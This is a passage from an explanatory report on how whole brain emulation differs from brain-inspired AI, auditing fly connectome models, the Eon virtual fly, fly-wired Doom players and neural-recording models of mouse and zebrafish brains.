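# Where brain emulation ends and brain-derived AI begins

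## What separates an emulation from brain-inspired AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to scan one particular brain in fine detail and build a software model from the scan, faithful enough to behave essentially as the original did. Brain-inspired AI is a looser category of systems that use parts, algorithms or data from brains without copying any particular brain.

Clear cases of emulation and brain-inspired AI are easy to tell apart, but many real projects fall somewhere in between. One model may have the measured wiring of a real fly and guessed values for almost everything else. Another may learn to predict a mouse's neural activity from recordings, with no map of the mouse's wiring. "Brain-derived system" is a convenient name for all of them because it doesn't specify which category a system belongs to. The distinction matters because different arguments apply to each category. For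 instance, the hope that an emulation would carry over a human being's values is about copies of people, and it does not automatically extend to a machine with a few circuits modeled on a brain's.

### What there is to copy

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. One neuron influences another at a synapse, a contact point that may be strong or weak and may excite or inhibit the receiving cell. Experience changes synapses, and a rule describing how they change is called a learning rule. In the classic one, proposed by the psychologist Donald Hebb, a cell that repeatedly takes part in firing another becomes more effective at firing it (summarised in a survey of brain-inspired computing by Shankar, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Chemicals called neuromodulators act more diffusely and shift how whole circuits behave.

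A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually down to single synapses. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Recording neural activity requires a living animal. Electrodes detect spikes directly, or a microscope films neurons carrying a fluorescent protein that glows when they are active.

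A brain's wiring alone leaves most of its activity undetermined. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that a connectome gives the route of each nerve fibre and the number of contacts it makes with a neighbour. It does not give the strength of the signal at each contact, how the contact changes with learning, or the effect of a dose of octopamine, an insect neuromodulator. A running model needs that information from other sources.

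### Same outputs, or same causes

Sandberg and Bostrom drew the standard distinction between simulating and emulating a brain in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means reproducing the low-level functions of one machine or program on another. In their usage, a simulation only has to reproduce the original's outward behavior. An emulation must also reproduce the chain of causes inside the original, at some "suitable level" of detail.

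A footnote gives a stricter version. Let *x(t)* be the state of the brain at time *t*, *I* its inputs and *O* its outputs. The brain moves from state to state by *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))* and produces *O(t) = g(x(t))*. The model has its own state *X*, dynamics *F* and output rule *G*. It simulates the brain if, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs, its state stays close to the brain's and its outputs match the brain's within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, *F = f* up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The relabelling lets a computer store a neuron's voltage as a number in memory. Requiring *F = f* rules out a model whose inner workings differ from the brain's and whose output rule has been arranged to hide the difference.

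No model of a brain would match the original exactly for long. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start in slightly different states will diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. By that standard, a copy can make a different choice from the original, as long as the original might have made that choice too.

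A model might reproduce the brain's dynamics at the level of spikes and ignore individual molecules. Whether that level is "suitable" depends on scale separation, Sandberg and Bostrom's term for the existence of a level at which the larger dynamics stop being sensitive to the details below. The consensus among the experts they polled at their 2007 workshop put the required level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. Nobody has shown that such a level exists for the human brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if it does not.

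*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the person's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely fabricate a plausible answer. An emulation of the person would retrieve the memory itself or report that there is none. The report attributes this difference to the diary containing far too little information to determine the state of the person's brain.

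The example slightly understates what simulations can do, since the diary model also gets the outputs wrong on questions the diary doesn't cover. A better imitator, built from a lifetime of text and video, might be wrong far less often. It still would not be an emulation, because the definition depends on how a system produces its answers.

Not everyone uses the words this way. *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a whole brain emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human" even over long timescales. A sufficiently good imitator would meet this definition, because it tests only behaviour. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, call an emulation a mechanistic simulation of the whole brain, which makes emulation a kind of simulation rather than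 its opposite. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, describes language models as successful brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), but denies that they are brain simulators in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press. His underlying point in both is that language models match some human behaviour with a different architecture. Readers learn very little from a claim that a system "simulates the brain" until the author explains what was matched.

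### The minimum for an emulation, and whether it must learn

Zanichelli and colleagues go on to define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have before it counts as a candidate at all. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, puts the criteria in one sentence. The model must:

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
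- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least "point neurons", which ignore a cell's shape and treat it as a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires;
- run at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

The five minimum conditions include neither learning nor neuromodulators. A model could meet all five with its connections frozen, so that it responded to the world but never formed a new memory. Most people imagine more than this when they hear that someone has emulated a brain. The report treats the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. It measures faithfulness separately, by how well the model's predictions match the biology, and counts the rules of synaptic change among the things that might turn out to be essential.

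Other standards do require learning. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria, a "functional brain emulation" at level 3 need only produce basic brain activity of the right kind, such as a sleeping or waking state. Level 4, the "species generic brain emulation", must show the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species. Level 5 must resemble one particular brain more than any other and retain most of its memories and skills. A frozen model would get no further than level 3. Schons's guide sets a stricter standard, which he calls biologically faithful emulation, that includes complete growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body.

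The minimal criteria also don't specify whose brain is being modeled. The original wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, published in 1986, was a composite of several worms. A model built on it might meet the criteria as worded without being a copy of any individual worm. This hardly matters for a worm but would matter a great deal for a person, so from here on "emulation" means a model of a particular brain unless the text says otherwise.

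### Neuromorphic AI and de novo AI

In writing about AI risk, "neuromorphic AI" has a specific meaning. A short entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of that writing appears, describes it as AI with most of its functionality copied from the human brain, by people who need to understand the workings only well enough to run them. The entry ranks it as less safe than two alternatives, whole brain emulation and "de novo" AI. De novo AI is designed or trained without copying the brain's mechanisms. Today's language models are de novo AI. They have artificial "neurons" and learn from human writing, but nobody took their architecture or weights from brain tissue.

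Taken literally, the LessWrong definition of neuromorphic AI is too broad, because an emulation of a named person would also have most of its functionality copied from a human brain. The definition needs the added condition that the system copies no particular person. Even then, it would include Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4, the species generic emulation, which is an emulation by method but would think and learn like a human in general rather than like a particular person.

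How well the builders understand a system doesn't determine whether it is an emulation, since an emulation and a neuromorphic system could be equally opaque. Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that emulation needs little understanding of the whole system. A database of the low-level parts and the local rules for how they change should be enough, so the builders might run a working mind without learning how it produces intelligence.

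Engineers use "neuromorphic" in a different sense, to describe hardware. Shankar and colleagues use "neuromorphic computing" to mean building energy-efficient chips that mimic neurons and synapses more closely than ordinary processors do. The two senses are independent. Their survey covers spiking versions of the transformer, the architecture behind language models, which are de novo AI adapted to run in a brain-like way, while an emulation could run on ordinary graphics processors. Knowing that a system runs on a neuromorphic chip therefore doesn't help a judge determine whether it was built from anyone's brain. The hardware does raise a separate philosophical question. In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Brinz (2026) considers whether a machine with physical counterparts of neurons might duplicate a brain, whereas software shares only a mathematical structure with it.

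### How far the science has got

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The closest attempt in size is a 2024 model from Fudan University in China, which Schons describes. It had all 86 billion neurons, ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, and simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of real speed. The researchers made an educated guess at the wiring by extrapolating from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution about a million times coarser than the width of a cell. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Although the model was based on a particular person's brain, it fails the minimal criteria because nothing in it resembles an accurate connectome.

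Researchers have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, only for small animals, namely several worms and adult fruit flies, which have roughly 140,000 neurons. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest densely mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, or around a millionth of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had proofread the human map.

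Recording is further behind. The 2025 report found that no method had captured a whole brain, defined as more than 90 percent of its neurons at once (95 percent on the website), at the resolution of single neurons and single spikes in any organism. The best recordings reached about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half of the neurons in the worm. For the fruit fly, the report gives up to 68 percent, though not quite at single-neuron resolution. Schons gives 1 percent in his guide, presumably because he counts only recordings that separate individual cells. These figures somewhat overstate progress, because most such recordings last minutes to hours, sample activity more slowly than neurons fire, and hold the animal's head or body still, so they miss most of what it does in a normal day. The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names experimental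 data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

The news since then has mostly been about models and plans. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Whether that claim holds depends on how much of the virtual fly came from measured wiring and how much the company's engineers added. (Philip Shiu, one of the report's five authors, holds equity in the company.) In May the Allen Institute in Seattle, where another of the authors works, reported estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a fly or a zebrafish, and a few decades for a human. Such estimates come largely from people who want the work to happen, and they depend on the missing recordings being made.

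Interest is also growing in "digital twins" of the brain. *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга* (Hi-News.ru, 2026), reporting on a recent review, describes a twin as a model of one person that keeps updating from measurements of the living brain and need not duplicate it at every level. The review concludes that nobody can yet scan a living human brain in the detail required. In November Stanford announced a project to build such a model, which will be trained on data its scientists plan to collect over five years. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) notes open questions about both its usefulness and its feasibility. As with the fly, it will not be obvious whether to call such a model an emulation or brain-inspired AI.

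### What a judge has to settle

Classifying a brain-derived system requires answering four questions, which are best taken in order because each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. **Where did each part come from?** A connection or a parameter may come from the brain being copied, from an average over other members of the species, from a machine-learning model's prediction, or from a guess. In the Fudan model the number of neurons was realistic and the wiring was mostly inference.
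2. **Does the model work as the brain does?** Matching outputs cannot settle this, as the diary shows. A stronger test is to silence or stimulate the same neurons in the brain and in the model and compare what follows.
3. **If some parts are copied and others machine-learned, is the result still a human mind?** Here the technical literature offers little help. Sandberg and Bostrom put subjective experience and personal identity at the top of their ladder and then declined to examine them.
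4. **Which risk arguments apply?** An argument that relies on an emulation having a human's values needs the parts that produce those values to be present and working. If they are missing, the argument fails for that system, however much brain data went into the rest.

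## Sorting measured from added parts in models built from wiring diagrams

A single brain model can mix parts of very different origin, so anyone judging it has to ask about each part separately. Seven parts matter in most models:

- the wiring, or which neurons connect to which;
- the connection strengths, including whether each connection excites or inhibits;
- the properties of individual cells, such as how much input makes a neuron fire;
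- the learning rule;
- chemical signalling beyond ordinary synapses, by neuromodulators and by small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides;
- innate drives, the built-in motives and reactions such as hunger and fear;
- the link to a body, which turns events in the world into neural activity and neural activity into movement.

A part of the model may come from the copied brain, a species average, an inference or a value set by hand. The modellers may also have trained it, which means letting an algorithm adjust it until the model performs some task. They also quite often leave parts out.

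The fruit fly is the best animal to practise on, because several groups have built running models from its connectome and described them in enough detail to check. Even its measured wiring contains some inference. Michał Januszewski of Google, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, described using a generative model to paint over the seams between blocks of tissue so that later programs could ignore them. It is still fair to call such wiring measured, because apart from the seams, the tracing software works from images of that fly's own tissue.

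### A whole fly brain with one free number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the model behind much of the recent news. It runs 127,400 neurons, with wiring from FlyWire, a connectome of one adult female fly's brain. Every neuron obeys the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" equations. Its voltage drifts back to a resting level unless input pushes it away, and when the voltage reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets. For neuron *i*:

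- *dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T*
- *dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ*
- whenever neuron *j* fires, *gᵢ* changes by *wⱼᵢ*

Here *v* is the voltage and *g* is the recent synaptic input, which fades with time. The resting level is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45. The time constants *T* and *τ* are 20 and 5 milliseconds. The weight *wⱼᵢ* is the number of synapses from *j* to *i* times a constant of 0.275 millivolts per synapse, with a positive sign if *j* excites and a negative sign if it inhibits.

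The synapse counts come from the individual fly. The plus and minus signs are inferred from the neurotransmitter each synapse uses, which a machine-learning classifier predicted from the microscope images. The electrical constants come from earlier experiments and models of *Drosophila* and are the same for every cell. The researchers chose the only free parameter, the 0.275 millivolts, so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made a feeding motor neuron, MN9, fire at roughly 80 percent of its maximum.

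The model also has no learning rule, no neuropeptides, no direct electrical contacts between cells and no internal state. It treats the neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, about 7 percent of the total, as ordinary excitatory cells. It represents innate drives only in part. The wiring includes the route from tasting sugar to extending the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), but nothing represents the hunger that would make a real fly more or less willing to extend it.

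The inferred signs matter more than the free parameter. Raising or lowering the 0.275 millivolts by 30 percent, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, reduced the model's accuracy only from 91 to 88 or 85 percent. About a quarter of the fly's neurons use glutamate, which can excite or inhibit in *Drosophila*, and the researchers assumed that it always inhibits. When they instead assumed that it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. Earlier experiments support the original assumption, but the model applies it uniformly to tens of thousands of cells.

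### What the "95 percent" measures

To test the model, Shiu and colleagues used light to switch chosen neurons on or off in living flies (optogenetics) and compared the results with the model's predictions. As a control, they also ran the model with its connection strengths shuffled at random. Driving the sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled strengths. So the response depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network's size.

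Some predictions were new. Taste neurons called Ir94e were thought to attract flies to low salt, but in the model they inhibited feeding. The model also predicted that this inhibition would be too weak to stop a response to strong sugar. Both predictions held in real flies. The model also did well on a separate circuit that makes the fly clean its antennae. This is better evidence than the feeding results alone, because the researchers had set the free parameter using a feeding neuron.

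Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of the model's 164 testable predictions were correct. The model is often said to predict motor output "with approximately 95% accuracy", as the blog *Science & Tech Frontiers* (2026) puts it, but the paper reports no such accuracy. The 95 percent probably comes from one part of the 164, a screen of 106 cell types that tested whether activating each type would make the fly extend its proboscis. The model was right about 10 of the 11 types it predicted would have this effect and 91 of the 95 it predicted would not, which is 101 of 106, or 95 percent.

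Only 14 of the 106 types had any effect, so a program that always answered no would have scored 87 percent. Shiu and colleagues point to the same imbalance and give 84 percent as the model's accuracy outside the screen. The screen was still a success, because 10 of the model's 11 positive answers were right, which is very unlikely by chance when so few types are positive. But nearly all of these predictions concern whether something happens, or in which direction it changes, in two small circuits. The researchers warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Nobody has measured what share of a fly's whole behaviour the model gets right.

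The model's mistakes also tend to fall where the audit finds something missing. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting other inhibitory cells. The model misses this effect because its neurons are silent until something drives them, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to lift. The model also failed to predict that flies need Usnea, another cell type, for feeding. When the researchers blocked neuropeptide processing in Usnea, flies behaved as if the cell were silenced, which suggests that it works through a kind of signal the model lacks.

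### Training the unknown values on a task

Instead of giving every cell the same constants, researchers can fit them through training. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. According to a summary by the Turaga Lab, one of the groups behind it, the model has 64 identified cell types, about 44,000 neurons and over a million connections. The neurons sit on a hexagonal grid that matches the repeating columns behind the fly's eye. The network is convolutional, so its wiring is a measured local pattern of connections repeated across the grid, not a neuron-by-neuron copy.

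The researchers kept the wiring and trained the cells' electrical properties and the effect of a single synapse until the network could perform a motion-vision task. Shiu and colleagues count 734 free parameters in what appears to be this model, against one in their own. The trained network then predicted the activity of real neurons across the motion pathway. Because the training target was the task and not the neurons' activity, this agreement is evidence that wiring and function together pin down a good deal of what the connectome omits. (Models fitted directly to recordings need a different check.)

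The method depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Motion detection is a reasonable guess for cells behind an eye and can serve as a training target. The target is much less clear for a circuit involved in fear, let alone for a whole human brain. Training also finds values that are good enough for the chosen task, which may differ from those in the animal. That difference matters more if the model has to work for the same reasons as the brain than if it only has to get the right answers.

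### The Eon fly and its body

Eon Systems combined both models with a virtual body. The company's 8 March announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from four ingredients: the graph of connections, synapse counts as weights, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit, and the integrate-and-fire equations. These are the ingredients of the 2024 brain model, and 91 percent matches that model's score on its 164 predictions. The model was scored before it had a body, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately the embodied fly behaves.

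Eon Systems published a more careful technical account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system works in a loop. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons, the brain model updates, a few of its output neurons steer the body, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The brain wiring comes from the female fly mapped by FlyWire, and the body's shape from an X-ray scan of another fly.

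In the video, the fly walks toward food, stops to clean off imaginary dust and then eats. The copied brain and the added parts share the credit differently for each behaviour:

- **Feeding.** Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and the signal travels through the copied circuit to MN9. This is the behaviour that owes most to the measured wiring, though Eon chose how strongly the sugar drives the taste neurons.
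- **Grooming.** Virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the copied circuit passes the signal to neurons known to trigger cleaning. Controllers outside the brain model then move the legs.
- **Steering and speed.** Two types of output neuron set the turning and a third sets forward speed. Eon picked the conversion from neural activity to movement by hand, and describes such choices as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen".
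- **Walking.** The steps themselves come from controllers trained to imitate real flies. The brain model tells them where to go and how fast, much as a driver directs a car without knowing how the engine works (the comparison is Eon's).
- **Vision.** The trained visual model feeds its activity into the brain model, but Eon calls the result "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour. A looming shadow activates escape neurons in the brain model, but the body has no escape behaviour yet.

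A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from its brain to its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's model uses a handful, and largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormonal changes. *Science & Tech Frontiers* nevertheless reported that the simulated fly's behaviour emerged entirely from the wiring, with no external code specifying it. Eon contradicts this in its own account, and warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can produce an animal's full range of behaviour.

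The realistic walking should count for least, because engineers can produce it without copying a brain. As Eon notes, a virtual fly that Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 walks and flies convincingly under controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, an algorithm tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. A real fly's anatomy constrains the virtual body, but the controller contains no copied circuit, so it is de novo AI.

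A simulated body can walk realistically even when its brain model comes from the wrong animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a virtual fly body the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. They fed signals from the body's 148 sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They didn't change the worm's wiring, but trained a separate network to turn the activity of its motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The result walked like a fly. Brunton and colleagues call it biologically meaningless and say that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. One reviewer pointed out that they hadn't tested this. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have contributed a useful rhythm. Even if both reviewers are right, lifelike walking doesn't show that a brain model is faithful.

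Brunton rushed out the sphinx in response to Eon's video, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga, a senior author of the visual-system model, told the magazine that any random network attached to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's was more accurate because the company had not published the specifics. The magazine reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the pieces, but Eon's account describes hand-made mappings and imitation-trained controllers. The two descriptions may partly overlap, since reinforcement learning is one way to train a controller to imitate. The difference still matters because a trained link between brain and body can learn to compensate for an inaccurate brain model, while a few fixed mappings leave much less room for that.

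Going by Eon's description, Turaga's objection is strong for walking but weaker for feeding and grooming. A random brain would probably not make the fly eat when it tasted sugar, because only 1 in 100 shuffled versions of the bodiless model activated MN9. Putting a shuffled brain into the same body would test this, and the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley proposed a similar control to The Transmitter. Eon reports no such test in its account.

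Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, conceded to the magazine that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly". He prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" is the better term, because a digital twin in the usual sense keeps updating from a living original, and the fly whose wiring was mapped is dead.

### The male connectome and its video games

Eon's controllers stand in for a nerve cord that the FlyWire map doesn't include. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues), published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, maps both the brain and nerve cord of one adult male fly. The map covers about 166,700 neurons and roughly 125 million synaptic connections. A modeller can now follow measured wiring from the eyes and antennae to the neurons that drive the muscles, and so replace some of what Eon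 had to add.

The new map also shows why it matters which fly a part came from. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 12 percent of neurons in the male brain are wired differently between the sexes, compared with 4 percent in the female brain. A model that takes its wiring from a male and its cell properties or visual pathway from females is a composite, even if every part came from a real fly.

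The files still leave several of the audit's rows empty. They give connection strengths as synapse counts, and Janelia's *Download the dataset* says the neurotransmitters are predicted. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what developers must choose for themselves: how neurons accumulate input and fire, how synapse counts become weights, whether connections can change, what the sensory neurons receive, and which activity counts as an action.

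Within days people had made those choices and connected the fly model to video games. The software engineer Alex Wormuth chose *Doom*, a shooting game. The fullest description is in Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* ("They taught a fruit fly to play Doom"). The program converts each frame into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the model's light-sensing cells, and converts the model's neural activity into commands to move, turn or shoot. When the player's character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which alters nearly 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, where real flies form learned associations.

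Wormuth's model is unusual in having a learning rule, which he based on a real fly circuit. But he warns that there is no evidence yet that the model learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning. In another demonstration, the developer Jessica Paquette connected the map to *Super Mario 64*. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes her video, in which Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

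IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* ("The map of a fly's brain now runs Doom") explains that the developers chose which cells correspond to which game commands. A fly has no neurons for commands such as firing a shotgun, and the mapping does not reproduce how the insect controls its own muscles. Some developers acknowledge this kind of limit. *Neural Canvas* (2026) is a demonstration in which the simulated fly makes "illustrative movements", and its data file labels it as "not a validated whole-fly emulation".

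Playing the game better would not make any of these systems more like a fly. Suppose a developer replaced the hand-made association with one trained on the game. Let *u(t)* be the game's signals at time *t* and *r(t)* the activity of all the model's neurons. The fly network updates by *r(t+1) = F(r(t), u(t))*, and the command to the game is *y(t) = W r(t)*, a weighted sum of neural activity. Training changes only the readout weights *W*, so *F* stays the same. Because thousands of neurons each respond a little differently to the recent past, there is often some weighted sum that gives a useful command.

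Engineers call this reservoir computing, and ESA's *The Connectome of a Fly as a Computational Reservoir* (2024) explains that they normally wire the fixed network at random. If a random network can work too, a system that plays *Doom* well using a fly connectome shows that the network kept enough information about the game and that training found a good readout, but not that the fly's wiring helped. The sphinx walked for much the same reason, with a more elaborate trained network in place of *W*.

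To test whether the wiring helps, researchers can compare it with a scrambled version in which each neuron keeps its number of connections but has different partners. Popular AI reports that an October 2026 preprint found an advantage for the male fly's real wiring on two artificial cognitive tasks. Another study found no consistent advantage in hashing, a way of turning data into short codes. Even a large, reliable advantage would be a finding about brain-inspired AI, because it would mean that evolution had produced a useful network design. A system using that design could still be nothing like a fly.

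### The systems side by side

The table applies the audit to the five systems. "Missing" means that the model has no counterpart to that part of the animal.

| Part | Fly brain model (2024) | Visual-system model (2024) | Eon fly (2026) | Reinforcement-learning fly (2025) | *Doom* fly (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Measured in one female | Measured pattern, repeated across the eye | From the two 2024 models | None from a brain | Measured in one male |
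| Connection strengths | Synapse counts measured, signs inferred, overall scale set by hand | Synapse counts measured, effect per synapse trained on a task | From the two 2024 models | Trained on a task | Synapse counts measured, scaled by the developer; nearly 4,200 connections can change in play |
| Cell properties | Species values, the same for every cell | Trained on a task | From the two 2024 models | None from a brain | Chosen by the developer |
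| Learning rule | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing; an engineering algorithm did the training | Set by hand, based on a fly memory circuit; no proven learning |
| Chemical signalling | Missing; dopamine and similar cells act as ordinary excitatory ones | Missing | Missing | Missing | Two dopamine neurons carry a punishment signal set by hand |
| Innate drives | Some reflexes in the wiring, no hunger | Missing | Some reflexes in the wiring, no hunger | Missing; engineers set the goals | Reflexes in the wiring, if the model reproduces them; damage counts as punishment by the developer's choice |
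| Link to a body | None | None | Mappings set by hand, movement controllers trained by imitation | Controller trained by reinforcement learning | No fly body; links to the game set by hand |

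## Sorting what models trained on neural recordings take from the brain

The fly models start from a wiring diagram and have to fill in the activity. Other projects start from recordings of activity and use no wiring diagram. What their models take from the brain depends almost entirely on how the recordings are used in training.

Neural recordings can contribute to a model in three ways. The model can be trained to reproduce them. They can serve as an extra training signal for a model whose main task is something else, such as predicting text. Or researchers can study them, form an idea about how brains work and build that idea into an AI system without training it on the recordings.

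### Where the recordings enter the mathematics

Training adjusts a model's parameters, *θ*, to reduce a number called the loss. When recordings are the target, the loss is the prediction error on neural activity, averaged over all *T* time steps and *N* neurons:

*L(θ) = (1/TN) Σₜ Σₙ | yₙ(t) − ŷₙ(t; θ) |*

Here *yₙ(t)* is the recorded activity of neuron *n* and *ŷₙ(t; θ)* is the model's prediction. Other measures of error can replace the absolute difference. Either way, brain data determines the learned parameters, though engineers choose the architecture.

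When recordings are an extra signal, the loss has two terms:

*L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_brain(θ)*

*L_task* is the ordinary error, for example on predicting the next word. *L_brain* measures the mismatch between the model's internal activity and brain activity recorded while a person or animal processed the same input. The weight *λ* controls how much task performance is given up for a closer match. At zero the recordings have no effect, and at very large values the model is trained almost entirely to match them. *λ* isn't the percentage of the model that comes from a brain, because its size depends on the units of the two terms, and even a large weight may barely change a model that can't match the recordings any better. Finding out what the brain data changed requires training the same model with *λ* = 0 and comparing the two.

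Borrowing a design idea from the brain adds no term to a model's training loss. Convolutional networks draw partly on research on nervous systems, as Donoso (2026) recounts in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, but a convolutional image classifier gets its weights from labelled pictures, so it is brain-inspired at most.

A project can also change how it uses neural recordings. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to train models of sensory systems, work out how those models represent the world, and then implement the representations in AI. The recordings would be the target at the start of such a project and a source of design ideas by the end.

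### A model of the mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, used recordings as the target. They filmed about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice watching videos, and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. The network has four parts:

- a perspective module, which uses eye tracking to work out what the mouse sees of the screen;
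- a modulation module, which turns running speed and pupil size into a signal of the animal's alertness;
- a core, which does most of the work and converts the video into visual features;
- a readout, which combines the features at one place in the image to predict one neuron.

The researchers trained a shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three parts to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video for each. For comparison, they trained complete models from scratch on the same four mice.

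The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by an estimate of the correlation a perfect model could achieve given the noise. On videos left out of training, the models with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of data to pass a median score of 0.65 in every mouse, while the models trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes. A model that scores 0.65 accounts for roughly 42 percent (0.65 squared) of the predictable variation.

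Wang and colleagues also tested the models on stimuli they had never used in training, including still photographs, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, the shared-core models passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of ordinary video from the new mouse, while the others took more than an hour. The researchers also compared the preferred edge orientations of about 30,000 real neurons with those of their model counterparts. For the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest tuning, the median difference was 4 degrees. Such a close match is hard to explain if the model had only memorised videos.

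The trained model also contains some information about anatomy. Another mouse came from MICrONS, the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, so its neurons have both recordings and a traced structure. Using only 512 weights from each neuron's readout, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas the neuron belonged to with 68 percent accuracy (chance is 25 percent) and which of 11 cell types it was with 32 percent accuracy (chance is 9 percent). According to Wang and colleagues, a companion study found that the weights also help predict which neurons connect, beyond what their physical closeness explains. Recordings of activity therefore carry some information about structure, but 32 percent accuracy is too low to identify a neuron's type reliably, and the model doesn't contain the wiring even though its weights are statistically related to it.

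The model's core is made of standard engineering components, and its parameters reflect data from eight mice. Only the parts fitted afterwards are specific to one mouse. The model covers excitatory neurons in part of the visual system of a mouse passively watching a screen. It produces no movement, and the running and pupil data it uses must come from a real animal.

Wang and colleagues describe their work as progress towards a "functional digital twin" of the mouse visual system. Their model simulates part of a brain, but it isn't an emulation because the steps it takes from video to predicted response don't correspond to steps in the mouse. It also isn't neuromorphic AI, because it only predicts neural responses. If someone built its trained core into a robot's vision system, the robot would be using brain-derived AI.

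### Forecasting a whole zebrafish brain

*ZAPBench*, the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), tests how well models forecast neural activity across most of a brain. The researchers recorded 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old zebrafish for two hours, at roughly one frame per second. They held the fish's head still but left its tail free, and a projected scene moved in response to its attempts to swim. The session had nine conditions with different visual stimuli.

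A model receives either 4 or 256 frames of past activity and predicts the next 32 frames, which span about half a minute. For eight of the nine conditions, the researchers used the first 70 percent of each recording for training, the next 10 percent for choosing between models and the last 20 percent for testing. They used the ninth condition, called TAXIS, only for testing. The score is the mean absolute error, as in the loss above, on a brightness signal that runs from about −0.25 to 1.5.

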